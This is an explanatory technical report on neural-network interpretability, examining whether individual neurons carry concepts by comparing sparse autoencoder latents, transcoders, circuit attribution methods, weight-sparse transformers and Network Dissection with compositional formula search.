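### Why a high weight is not recognition

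When a concept is rare, it is hard to conclude that a neuron recognises it just because the concept's latent adds a lot to that neuron. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of tokens, or 1,300 in a million. A neuron could fire on all of these and still fire on 5% of tokens overall, or 50,000 in a million. Only 2.6% of its firings would then be on Arabic. Arabic would be 20 times as likely as usual when the neuron fires, but the text would still almost certainly be something else.

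The Arabic latent could have a high decoder weight for this neuron, since the weight describes what happens when the latent is active, however often that is. Ablating the neuron might also reduce the latent's activation considerably. The neuron "recognises" Arabic if that only means responding to every Arabic token (sensitivity), but not if it also means responding to little else (specificity).

If we score the neuron's firing and the presence of Arabic script as 0 or 1 at each token, the correlation between them is just 0.16, close to the 0.18 for the base64 latent. A correlation of that size could therefore come from a neuron that fires on every example of the concept and on many other things, or from one that responds to the concept only occasionally. Telling these apart requires looking at what activates the neuron, as Bricken and colleagues did.

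The decoder can help with this if we use all of a neuron's weights, not just the one for the latent we started from. If the latents are roughly uncorrelated, latent i's share of neuron j's variance is Dⱼᵢ² times the latent's variance, divided by the neuron's variance. A neuron that mainly responds to tables should have one dominant share, from the "table" latent. In the example with tables and chairs, neuron 2's decoder weights are fairly close, 0.8 for "table" and 1 for "chair", but "table" contributes only 19% of the variance and "chair" 81%.

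### Claude 3 Sonnet and the meaning of 0.3

Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They randomly sampled latents from their SAE with about 1 million latents and computed each one's correlation with every MLP neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the two. Correlation was the natural measure because this SAE reconstructs the residual stream, so its decoder has no entries for MLP neurons.

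*Scaling Monosemanticity* concludes that the vast majority of latents have no strongly correlated neuron, because for 82% of latents the highest correlation with any neuron is 0.3 or less. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that 0.3 is a very high correlation for so much data. When the post simulated unrelated latents and neurons, the highest correlation was below 0.02. Theory predicts a maximum of about 0.015, because chance correlations over 100,000 tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.003 and the post roughly estimates that there are 240,000 neurons. The post infers that latents are far more correlated with neurons than chance would allow, even if the correlations are not strong in absolute terms. One reply agrees that 0.3 is high and points out that the other 18% of latents must have still higher correlations.

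The objection is correct about chance, but few people would expect a latent and a neuron to be unrelated. Neurons in earlier layers helped produce the activations the SAE was trained on. A latent and a neuron can also be correlated just because both are somewhat more active in code than in prose. It is more useful to compare the neuron with one that could replace the latent. At a correlation of 0.3, a linear prediction from the neuron explains only 0.3², or 9%, of the latent's variance.

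One question in the post is whether a simple random process could produce a correlation of 0.3 without giving individual neurons a lot of weight. Summing independent neurons comes close. If a latent is the sum of n independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each is 1/√n, or about 0.3 for 11 neurons. The post also treats 0.3 as a typical value, but the published figure is an upper limit for 82% of the sample, and many of those latents may have a much lower correlation with their best-matching neuron.

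The 82% figure is therefore good evidence that most of these latents are not copies of neurons. It is weaker evidence that no neuron responds to their concepts, because a neuron that fires on every example of a rare concept can still have a low correlation with it. The figure also counts every latent equally, so if the 18% with better matches are active much more often than the rest, they could account for a large share of what the SAE does on a typical token.

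### Cunningham's puzzle

Latents that correlate only weakly with every neuron raise a theoretical problem, which Hoagy Cunningham describes in *Some additional SAE thoughts*. An MLP can make new information available to later layers only through its nonlinear function, because anything a later layer can read after a linear step could also be read before that step with different weights. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But the features that SAEs find in MLP activations seem to be spread over many neurons, so each feature changes any one neuron only slightly, and over a small enough range any smooth function is almost linear. It seems to follow that these features cannot be where the important computation happens, and that researchers need to bring individual neurons back into the explanation.

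Cunningham no longer accepts this argument. He considers a layer of 100 neurons with the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and compares a feature on one neuron with a feature spread equally over all 100. A direction of length 1 spread equally over 100 neurons has a weight of 1/√100, or 0.1, on each. Spreading the feature this way looks like a problem because of the GELU's outputs.

| Feature | Input to each neuron | Output if positive | Output if negative |
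|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, strength 1 | ±1 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| 100 neurons, strength 1 | ±0.1 | 0.054 | −0.046 |
| 100 neurons, strength 10 | ±1 | 0.84 | −0.16 |

When a feature's strength is all on one neuron, its positive and negative values have very different effects. If the strength is spread over 100 neurons, the effects are nearly the same size, as they would be if the activation function were linear. But making the feature 10 times as strong brings every neuron back into the range where the function bends. For n neurons, the feature must therefore be √n times as strong, not n times as Cunningham had implicitly assumed, which makes it much more plausible that a network could use widely spread features.

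The solution requires a feature's weights to have mostly the same sign. If half of the 100 weights are 0.1 and half are −0.1, the curves cancel exactly, because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x. The output along the feature's direction is then half the input at every strength, which is a straight line again. The solution also requires few features to be active at once, since stronger inputs also interfere more with one another. In Cunningham's simulations, spreading each feature over more neurons makes room for a larger number of nearly perpendicular directions, but fewer features can be active together before the response becomes almost straight. He chose the cut-offs arbitrarily and does not claim that real layers work this way.

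His argument removes one reason to dismiss latents spread across many neurons as artefacts of the SAE. It also shows that individual neurons can carry out a nonlinear computation without any of them detecting its result. In the example, each of the 100 neurons makes the same small but essential contribution to the bend in the curve and holds 1% of the direction's squared length, so no neuron is a better candidate than the others for the one that detects the feature.

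### Linking latents to the network through its weights

If an SAE rebuilds the residual stream, researchers can still relate its latents to other parts of the network by comparing weights. Liu and Deng (2026) interpret latents this way in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, without collecting texts that activate them. They compare a latent's encoder vector with the network's token embeddings to find which input tokens tend to activate the latent. They multiply its decoder vector by the network's output weights, much as Bricken and colleagues did, to find which output tokens it makes more likely. They also calculate how the decoder vector affects the next layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens.

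In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the latents favoured a coherent group of output tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". That share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, but they also tested whether latents affected the tokens they favoured by setting the latents to zero. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the score of a latent's main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. The median for comparison latents, which had no coherent group, was 0.02 to 0.13.

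A dictionary's encoder and decoder vectors can give very different results. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many latents had encoder vectors that matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none had decoder vectors that favoured a coherent group of output tokens. By the last layer, more than half had such decoder vectors, and hardly any had such encoder vectors. This is a good reason to keep the encoder weight and the decoder weight separate when tracing latents to neurons. Liu and Deng, however, connect latents to tokens and attention heads rather than to neurons. They also remove latents and measure the effect on the network, whereas the ablation effect defined above requires removing a neuron and measuring the effect on a latent.

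The same kind of comparison does work for MLP neurons, because each has input weights that determine which directions in the residual stream activate it. If those weights point in nearly the same direction as the "table" latent, then tables should activate the neuron. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested labels produced this way. They sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Gemma-2-2B, found the latents in public SAEs most closely aligned with each neuron's input weights, and used the latents' descriptions as partial descriptions of the neuron.

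Their test of *faithfulness* checks whether a description names something that activates the neuron. A language model writes 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that do not, and the description passes if the neuron's peak activation is significantly higher on the first set. Their test of *completeness* checks whether the neuron's descriptions together cover the texts that activate it most. For each such text, a language model must pick the right description from five, four of which belong to other neurons.

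Avrahamy and colleagues used the SAE labels as a baseline for ROTATE, a method they had developed. ROTATE finds a neuron's components by searching for directions close to the neuron's own weights that are strongly associated with only a few tokens in the vocabulary. It uses high kurtosis to identify these directions and needs no SAE or texts. The scores below are ranges across layers and models.

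| Source of the labels | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.46–0.71 | 0.49–0.60 |
| SAE latents | 0.33–0.49 | 0.36–0.49 |
| Random baseline | 0.17–0.25 | 0.20 |

The SAE labels did clearly better than chance, so an SAE together with the network's weights contains information about individual neurons. This counts against the strongest reading of La Rosa and Gilpin's claim, that no added analysis could help. But more than half of the labels failed the faithfulness test, and passing is only modest evidence, since the random baseline passed about a fifth of the time. A neuron can also pass for several unrelated descriptions, because the test does not require it to be inactive on everything else.

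Avrahamy and colleagues tried two sets of descriptions for the latents, an existing public set and one they generated with the procedure they used for ROTATE. Both gave similar results, which suggests that poor wording was not the main problem. More likely, the SAE's directions fit the neuron's weights poorly. The SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, and their loss did not reward directions that matched the inputs of particular neurons. Researchers who want to label neurons therefore seem better off starting from the neuron, at least in these two models.

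### Latents that copy neurons

In some dictionaries, many latents match individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied *transcoders*, which, like SAEs, have latents with encoder and decoder vectors. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that leaves it. An MLP neuron's input and output weights lie in the same two spaces as a transcoder latent's encoder and decoder vectors, so neurons and latents can be compared directly. The study was partly a response to the finding by Arora and colleagues that a language model's circuits can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents.

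Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a *neuron feature* if both of its vectors closely match the weights of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest, and accounted for 58% and 83% of all latent activations. Neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other latents on average, so a minority of the dictionary can produce most of the activations.

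For these latents, we can identify the same neuron from the weights and from the activations. Given one token on which a neuron feature fires and one on which it does not, we can use the neuron's activation to tell them apart about 98% of the time in the median case. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that matched these neurons, and removing the latents' contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

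Even so, a neuron feature's name may not fit the neuron it matches. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features typically fired only about a third as often as their neurons. So if a neuron feature fires only on tables, at least two-thirds of the neuron's firings have some other explanation or are too weak to activate the feature. The feature describes how the neuron behaves at its highest activations. This is consistent with another result from the same work, that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their highest activations but harder to interpret over their full range.

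The latents that did not match neurons were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts and looked for latents that appeared in both. Neuron features made up 78% of these shared latents in dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, but only 48% in dictionaries of about 1 million. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and a transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone, while the remaining latents scored only about 0.05.

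Some of those remaining latents represent concepts that no neuron isolates. The transcoders had latents for particular two-word phrases. The text that most activated the chosen latent contained the right phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the colour red activated three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder had cleaner "red" latents that combined two to four neurons. In cases like these, a short list of weighted neurons describes the latent better than any single neuron does.

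These figures do not transfer directly to SAEs. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the neurons' computation, which encourages its latents to copy them, while an SAE on the MLP activations is trained only to reconstruct the resulting vectors. Training choices also affect how closely latents match neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder with the neurons' directions instead of random ones, it reached the same loss sooner, and the share of latents whose encoder vectors resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Two dictionaries can therefore predict a layer equally well but lead to different conclusions about how far its concepts belong to single neurons.

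## Single neurons that do carry concepts

Tracing the latent for Arabic script back to neurons gave a list of 27, and even the neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of languages. Such a list does little to explain any single neuron on it, so neuron attribution may not be worth pursuing. Bricken and colleagues argue that researchers can only reverse-engineer a network by dividing it into parts that people can understand separately, because the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with model size. Neurons are the obvious parts to choose, but a polysemantic neuron is hard to understand separately from the rest.

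Arora and colleagues give several reasons to describe a network in terms of its neurons anyway. Neurons are the network's own units, so the description has no reconstruction error. They don't split or absorb one another as latents do. They also take no extra computation to obtain, whereas following a network through its training with SAEs does. The value of these advantages depends on how many neurons a task involves, since a team could inspect 100 neurons but not 50,000.

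### How researchers find and score a circuit

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Its *nodes* can be neurons or SAE latents, and its *edges* are the influences between them. A common test case is subject-verb agreement. A language model should score "have" higher than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" higher than "have" after "The secretary near the cars". Researchers measure the behaviour with one number, m, such as the difference between the two verbs' scores.

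To measure how much a neuron matters, researchers can run the model on the first sentence but give that neuron the activation it has on the second. The resulting change in m is the neuron's *indirect effect*. A separate run for each of several hundred thousand neurons would take too long, so *attribution* methods estimate all the effects together. The simplest method multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by the gradient, the slope of m with respect to that activation. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Feature Circuits*).

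The slope at a single point can give a wrong estimate. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 2 on the first sentence and 0 on the second. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but the swap would lower m by 1. *Integrated gradients* averages the slope over points between the two activations. Here the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × (−2) gives the correct −1. Marks and colleagues average over ten points.

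The nodes with the highest scores form the circuit. To test it, researchers use *mean ablation*, which freezes a node at its average activation so that it no longer carries information about the particular sentence. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the value for the whole model, m(∅) is the value with every node frozen, and m(C) is the value with every node frozen except those in the circuit. *Completeness* uses the same formula, but with the circuit frozen and everything else left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with everything frozen. If the circuit alone gives 4.2, its faithfulness is 0.8. If freezing the circuit leaves 1.4, its completeness is 0.1.

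### Circuits of latents and circuits of neurons

Marks and colleagues compared latents and neurons in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, on four sentence patterns. About 100 SAE nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma explained most of the models' performance. Explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Freezing a few of the SAE nodes destroyed the behaviour, while doing the same with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Human raters also found the latents easier to interpret than the neurons.

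Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up. An SAE never reconstructs a layer perfectly, so Marks and colleagues added the error to the circuit as extra nodes. Each error node holds a whole vector, and they acknowledge that it is unfair to count one as equal to a single neuron. Without the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's activations, whether or not a nonlinear function has acted on it, so their neurons included coordinates of the residual stream and of the MLP outputs. There is much less reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates in those places.

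Arora and colleagues used MLP activations instead of MLP outputs, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE latents, and they closed this remaining gap with a better attribution rule called RelP (relevance patching).

RelP still multiplies a change in activation by a slope, but it takes the slope from a simplified copy of the model. The copy freezes each nonlinear step at its value for the current input, for example by treating the attention pattern as constant. It gives the same output as the original on that input, but its slopes are less erratic and take one backward pass to compute instead of ten. RelP also corrects for double counting. Each MLP neuron in a Llama model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its own slope and adding the results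 gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP therefore halves the slope at each such product.

Arora and colleagues selected circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought faithfulness and completeness close to perfect. Circuits of SAE latents were no sparser. The tests used the original model, so the simplified copy could not have inflated these scores. MLP activations also came close to SAEs in two Gemma 2 models, and a wider SAE made little difference. The large advantage that Marks and colleagues found for latents therefore seems to have come mostly from the choice of neurons and the attribution rule.

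The count of 100 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so the number of distinct neurons can be even smaller. In the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 ranks among the most important at three positions. Its activation is negative on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positive, though less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A neuron in layer 30 is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A neuron in layer 17 has a simpler pattern, with positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. All three plausibly help the model track grammatical number, but "plural" would be a good name only for the layer 17 neuron.

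### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement depends on a single property, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require an intermediate step. A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by going from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had already found these steps in a different model by using *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. Arora and colleagues looked for the steps in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

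For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. From these, Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six categories: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories.

They then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, all but "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state. They could choose a different factor for each group, which gave them some room to find a favourable one.

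The names fit the groups better than the individual neurons. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues chose them because they had good descriptions.

The best evidence for a single neuron comes from the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues took its highest-scoring neuron, in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. On most of them, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron's role is therefore fairly consistent across questions, though that role is a step in producing an answer and not a concept like Austin or Texas.

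*Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports a similar effect in Gemma-2-2B after about 20 hours of exploratory work. On a prompt that called for Austin, moving one neuron in layer 19 towards its value on a prompt that called for Sacramento raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15.4%. Most of the model's neurons were nonetheless polysemantic, and typically active on 10% to 25% of tokens. A neuron can evidently have a large effect on an answer without having a clear meaning.

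This direct evidence is useful because dictionary-based circuits can predict a model's behaviour while misrepresenting how the model produces it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small artificial model whose workings are known, where the transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. A circuit of the model's own neurons cannot contain this error, although a poor attribution rule can still select the wrong neurons.

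### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network to have compact circuits instead of searching for them in an ordinary network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over more neurons than necessary.

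They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and its main steps begin with two neurons in the first MLP. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote, so it detects the start of a string. The other is positive on double quotes and negative on single quotes. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string,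 where that signal determines the closing quote.

Each of these neurons comes close to carrying one nameable concept, most clearly within the task. On the full training data, only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning. The two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

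Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

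It is also unclear how well the circuits describe the models. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match what the model computes. This could happen because the mask can select any small set of nodes that does the task while the rest are frozen, so it might select a pathway that the intact model hardly uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test.

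Gao and colleagues do have other evidence for some circuits. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model made it much worse at the task. In another task, where the model must close a list with one bracket or two, the circuit estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They inferred that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

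Even a perfect account of these networks would not identify the neurons that carry concepts in an existing network. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed a "quote type" channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. But the bridge turns a change in one channel into a change along a direction in the dense model, which can involve many coordinates.

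### One neuron and four features

Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by making activations sparse, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. In their example of one on-off neuron and four features, described earlier, the network's average loss depends on how many of the features make the neuron fire.

| Features that make the neuron fire | Average loss |
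|---|---|
| None | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| One | ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 |
| Two | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Three | ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 |

The advantage of mixing features in one neuron grows with the number of features. With 100 features and one neuron, the loss is 4.61 if the neuron never fires, 4.55 if it fires for one feature, and 3.91 if it fires for 50, so a neuron with a clear meaning would barely reduce the loss.

The incentive comes from a shortage of neurons. With three on-off neurons, the network could represent A, B and C with one neuron each and D with all three off, which would bring the loss down to zero. Gao and colleagues ease this shortage by making their networks wider without adding nonzero weights, so their cleaner neurons are consistent with the argument. The neurons that remain polysemantic are consistent with it too. Gao and colleagues suggest that networks with millions of hidden units instead of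 thousands might get rid of the remaining mixture, but they also consider it possible that a little superposition is useful to a network.

The example is also very simplified, since real neurons have graded activations. Bricken and colleagues note that the argument applies to the loss used to train language models, but not necessarily to other losses, such as squared error.

### Different examples, different neurons

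The neurons in a task's circuit can differ greatly from one example to the next, so the 100-neuron circuit for verb agreement does not show that each task has its own fixed set of neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they defined the circuit as the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of only about 4% of each example's circuit.

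Ablating the recurring neurons, however, reduced accuracy on their own task by 27 to 29 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the recurring neurons of other tasks. The low figure of 4% may also be partly due to the size of the circuits. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is 23,000 to 35,000, many of which probably contribute very little, and 4% of that is still around a thousand. So a task may well have a stable core of neurons, along with a much larger set that changes from one example to the next.

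The neurons in a circuit also depend on the attribution rule. When Li and Subramani compared RelP with a version of integrated gradients, the neuron circuits that the two rules found for the same task had an average IoU of only 0.16. SAE latents did not solve these problems. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of latents were about as specific to their tasks as circuits of neurons, and only slightly more consistent across examples.

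A high attribution score means that a neuron's activation affects the answer to a particular task. Like a high decoder weight, it does not establish that the neuron recognises a concept. In the scene classifier, researchers might find 100 channels that together determine whether the answer is "dining room" or "kitchen" without finding one that responds mainly to tables.

These studies weaken the view that neurons are too muddled to be worth studying, but they do not make it possible to use an SAE to determine which concepts individual neurons carry. Arora and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on the model's output and used SAEs only for comparison. Gao and colleagues changed how the network was trained. Both studies got their evidence about neurons by examining the neurons directly, as La Rosa and Gilpin do when they compare a channel's map with annotated regions of a picture.

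## Measuring whether a neuron fires where a concept is

To tell whether a neuron fires on the table rather than on the chairs or the lamp, researchers need two maps of the same picture, one of the neuron's activations and one of where people see a table. Network Dissection, the method behind Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, introduced the standard way to compare them. La Rosa and Gilpin's compositional explanations are a later version of it. Both methods examine the network's own channels, so they involve no dictionary or training.

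### From an activation map to a score

The comparison needs a *probing dataset*, a collection of pictures in which people have marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues assembled one called Broden from five existing collections. It covers almost 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for scenes, such as "dining room", cover the whole picture.

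For one channel of a convolutional layer, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the channel's map.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest values.
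4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This gives a binary *firing mask*.
5. For each concept, compute the IoU of the firing mask and the concept's mask.

Each channel has its own threshold, set so that all channels fire at the same share of positions. This removes the differences in scale that make decoder weights hard to compare between neurons.

The last step gives the IoU for the whole dataset, which can differ a lot from the average of the IoUs for each picture. Suppose the two masks share 90 of the 100 pixels they cover in one picture and none of the 900 they cover in another. The two IoUs average 0.45, but the IoU for both pictures together is 90/1,000, or 0.09. A channel that fires widely in pictures without tables therefore gets a low score for "table", even if it closely matches the tables in other pictures.

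Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU between the two exceeds 0.04. The IoU scores form a grid with a row for each channel and a column for each concept. The highest score in a row shows which concept best fits that channel, and the highest score in the "table" column shows which channel best fits tables. La Rosa and Gilpin say an SAE cannot provide this neuron-level information.

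To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 pictures for each channel, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among the channels in AlexNet's fifth layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures that matter in that layer.

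### Formulas over concepts

The best single-concept description of a neuron can still be a poor one. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The best single concept for channel 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. When they allowed formulas combining up to ten concepts, the score rose to 0.17. The new formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the channel seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

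The formulas combine concept masks pixel by pixel. OR keeps the pixels that belong to either mask, AND keeps those that belong to both, and AND NOT removes the second mask's pixels from the first. The strip of six positions from the start of the report, where the neuron fires at 111000, shows the effect:

| Formula | Mask | Shared | Covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 110011 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
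| Wood | 110100 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Brown | 101011 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Table AND wood | 110000 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Table OR brown | 111011 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Brown AND NOT table | 001000 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| (Brown AND NOT table) OR wood | 111100 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

"Table AND wood" matches the neuron better than "table" or "wood" alone because it excludes the positions where only one of them occurs, and the neuron doesn't fire at any of those. The last formula matches better still, since it covers every position where the neuron fires and only one where it doesn't.

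With over a thousand concepts, Mu and Andreas could not test every formula, so they used *beam search*. It keeps the best few formulas found so far, extends each with one more concept in every possible way, and again keeps the best few. They kept ten at each step. If we keep three on the strip, the formulas left after the first extension are "table AND wood", "table OR brown" and "wood OR brown", with scores of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.50. "Brown AND NOT table" is the first half of the best formula, which scores 0.75, but it scores only 0.33 on its own, so the search drops it and ends at 0.67.

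Across the whole layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of this increase may come from overfitting to the dataset, since a higher limit only adds candidate formulas. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. A formula can look odd because the dataset has no label for what the channel detects. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a channel that responds to vertical rails.

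### Finding the best formula

La Rosa and Gilpin wanted to know how often beam search misses the best formula. With Broden's concepts, three operators and at most three concepts per formula, there are about 15 billion candidates. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) had earlier introduced a faster beam search that was guaranteed to find the best formula within the beam, but it could not recover a formula whose first half had already been dropped.

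The new search starts by rewriting the IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin separate the pixels that have one concept label from those that have several:

IoU = (shared pixels with one label + shared pixels with several) / (firing pixels + extra pixels with one label + extra pixels with several)

"Extra" pixels are those that the formula covers but where the neuron does not fire. Splitting pixels into those with one label and those with several doesn't change the score, but it separates the counts the computer can calculate exactly from those it has to estimate. A pixel with only one label cannot belong to two concepts, so among these pixels AND gives a count of zero, OR adds the two concepts' counts, and AND NOT leaves the first concept's count unchanged.

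For pixels with several labels, the counts give only a range for how many pixels a combination of concepts covers. Suppose the neuron fires on 50 of them, of which "table" covers 40 and "wood" covers 30. Then "table AND wood" covers 20 to 30, "table OR wood" covers 40 to 50, and "table AND NOT wood" covers 10 to 20. The computer can find these limits without comparing the masks pixel by pixel.

From such ranges, the algorithm calculates an upper bound and a guaranteed minimum for the best score each candidate can reach, with or without more concepts added. If no formula that begins with "lamp OR door" can exceed 0.06, and another candidate is certain to reach 0.07, it can discard every formula that begins with "lamp OR door". It always continues with the most promising candidate. It first calculates a loose bound quickly from totals for the whole dataset, then tightens it with counts for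 each picture. It stops when no remaining candidate could beat the best formula found.

The search cannot discard the best formula, because the optimistic bound is never below the true score. La Rosa and Gilpin prove this for formulas that add distinct concepts one at a time. The formula it finds is still the best only for a given dataset, activation range and maximum length.

The search took an average of about 96 minutes per channel for a ResNet-18 on the Broden dataset. It estimated the IoU of about 128 million candidates but had to compute the exact IoU of only 47. The original beam search took about as long, but a beam search that used the new estimates took two minutes.

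La Rosa and Gilpin compared the best formulas with those from beam search in three networks. The mean scores below include only channels where the two searches gave different formulas.

| Network | Suboptimal beam-search formulas | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

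The scores barely changed, but in roughly three-quarters or more of these cases, the two formulas contained different concepts. A channel's label can therefore depend on very small differences in overlap.

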